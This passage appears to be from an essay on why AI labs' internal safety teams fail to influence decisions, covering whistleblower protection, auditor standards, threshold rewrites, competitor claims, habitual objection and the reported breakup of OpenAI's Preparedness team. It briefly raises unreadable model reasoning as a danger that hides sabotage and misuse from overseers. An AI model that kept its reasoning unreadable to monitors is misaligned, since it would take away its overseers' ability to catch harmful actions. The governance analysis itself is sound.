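The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who objected to the voice product would probably not be protected. One who objected to the unreadable agent might be protected if they could point to a specific danger. The law does not require the company to follow a warning, and it does not cover warnings to journalists.

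Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

Those standards could cover only testing before release. Safety staff who can influence the standards should ask that they give the team a right to review a project before the company commits computing to it, and that they require executives to answer each recommendation in writing. An auditor could easily check both without judging whether any particular decision was right.

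### How recommendations fail

The most common failure is probably that the safety team reviews a capability after the company has spent the money. By then, customers may be expecting a launch and engineers may have spent a year on the project, so the team can argue only about safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company confirmed on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold and released it two days later. A recommendation that week not to build Astra would have come too late to be useful. A company can detect this problem by checking whether it approved the budget before the team's first review.

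Sometimes a company changes the threshold while it is deciding about a model. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its 2025 framework in August while it was reviewing Astra, though Axios reports that OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader tightening of standards. The framework had said OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level before the update, so OpenAI had to plan new rules and judge a model at the same time.

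Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological weapons on May 26, 2026, and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the following month. The timing doesn't prove that the company changed the threshold to suit the models. The team should judge the model by both the old and new wording and compare the results to find out whether a change affected the decision. METR's template would also help, because it requires a committee to approve any change at least two weeks before it takes effect.

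Executives may also cite competitors without evidence. This is easy to recognize because they refer to "others" or "the Chinese" and give no product, date or test result. The team can record each prediction about competitors and check it a year later. If an executive predicted five competing launches within six months and only one happened, the company should give the next prediction less weight. If the executive was right, the team should expect competitors to launch sooner in future.

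Safety teams have their own bad habit, which is to refuse almost everything. Suppose 5% of proposals are truly dangerous. One team objects to 95% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the harmless ones. Another objects to 80% of the dangerous ones but only 10% of the harmless ones. The chance that a proposal is dangerous, given that the team objects, is

- for the team that objects to nearly everything: 0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.855) ≈ 5%
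- for the selective team: 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095) ≈ 30%

An executive learns almost nothing from an objection by a team that routinely objects, but a good deal from one by a selective team, even though the selective team misses more dangers. Copied paragraphs, an empty section on lost benefits, and recommendations that nobody reopens are signs that a team is objecting out of habit. A team can guard against this by also writing down when it thinks a project should go ahead, as it did for voice cloning.

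A team can also lose its standing, so that even a well-argued recommendation has no effect. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) described this as part of a pattern, since OpenAI had already dissolved two other safety groups, Superalignment and one that worked on readiness for AI as capable as people.

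An OpenAI spokesperson disputed the report on August 18, saying that the company had not disbanded the team and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. In both accounts, senior staff in separate teams now handle the different risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

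There is a reasonable case for spreading the work this way. The Next Web points out that a central team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, and that its members may be far from the engineers who build the models. Many security departments have moved specialists into product teams for this reason. OpenAI also restricted Astra in August, after the reported breakup, so the new arrangement did not stop the company from slowing down.

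But some dangers span several subjects. Unreadable reasoning makes cyberattacks, biological misuse and sabotage harder to notice, and a biology specialist might reasonably assume someone else is objecting to it. Specialists who work in product teams may also depend on the people whose projects they criticize. Jain could bring the separate concerns together if she has the time and authority, but OpenAI has not said who would make the final objection in such a case.

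Staff can usually tell when a safety team is losing its standing. The team starts to learn about projects from launch announcements, its recommendations get no written reply, and the company reassigns the team's leader without naming a successor. A company that spreads its safety work across several teams can avoid much of this if it names one person who must approve or reject each major project and lets that person take disagreements to the board.
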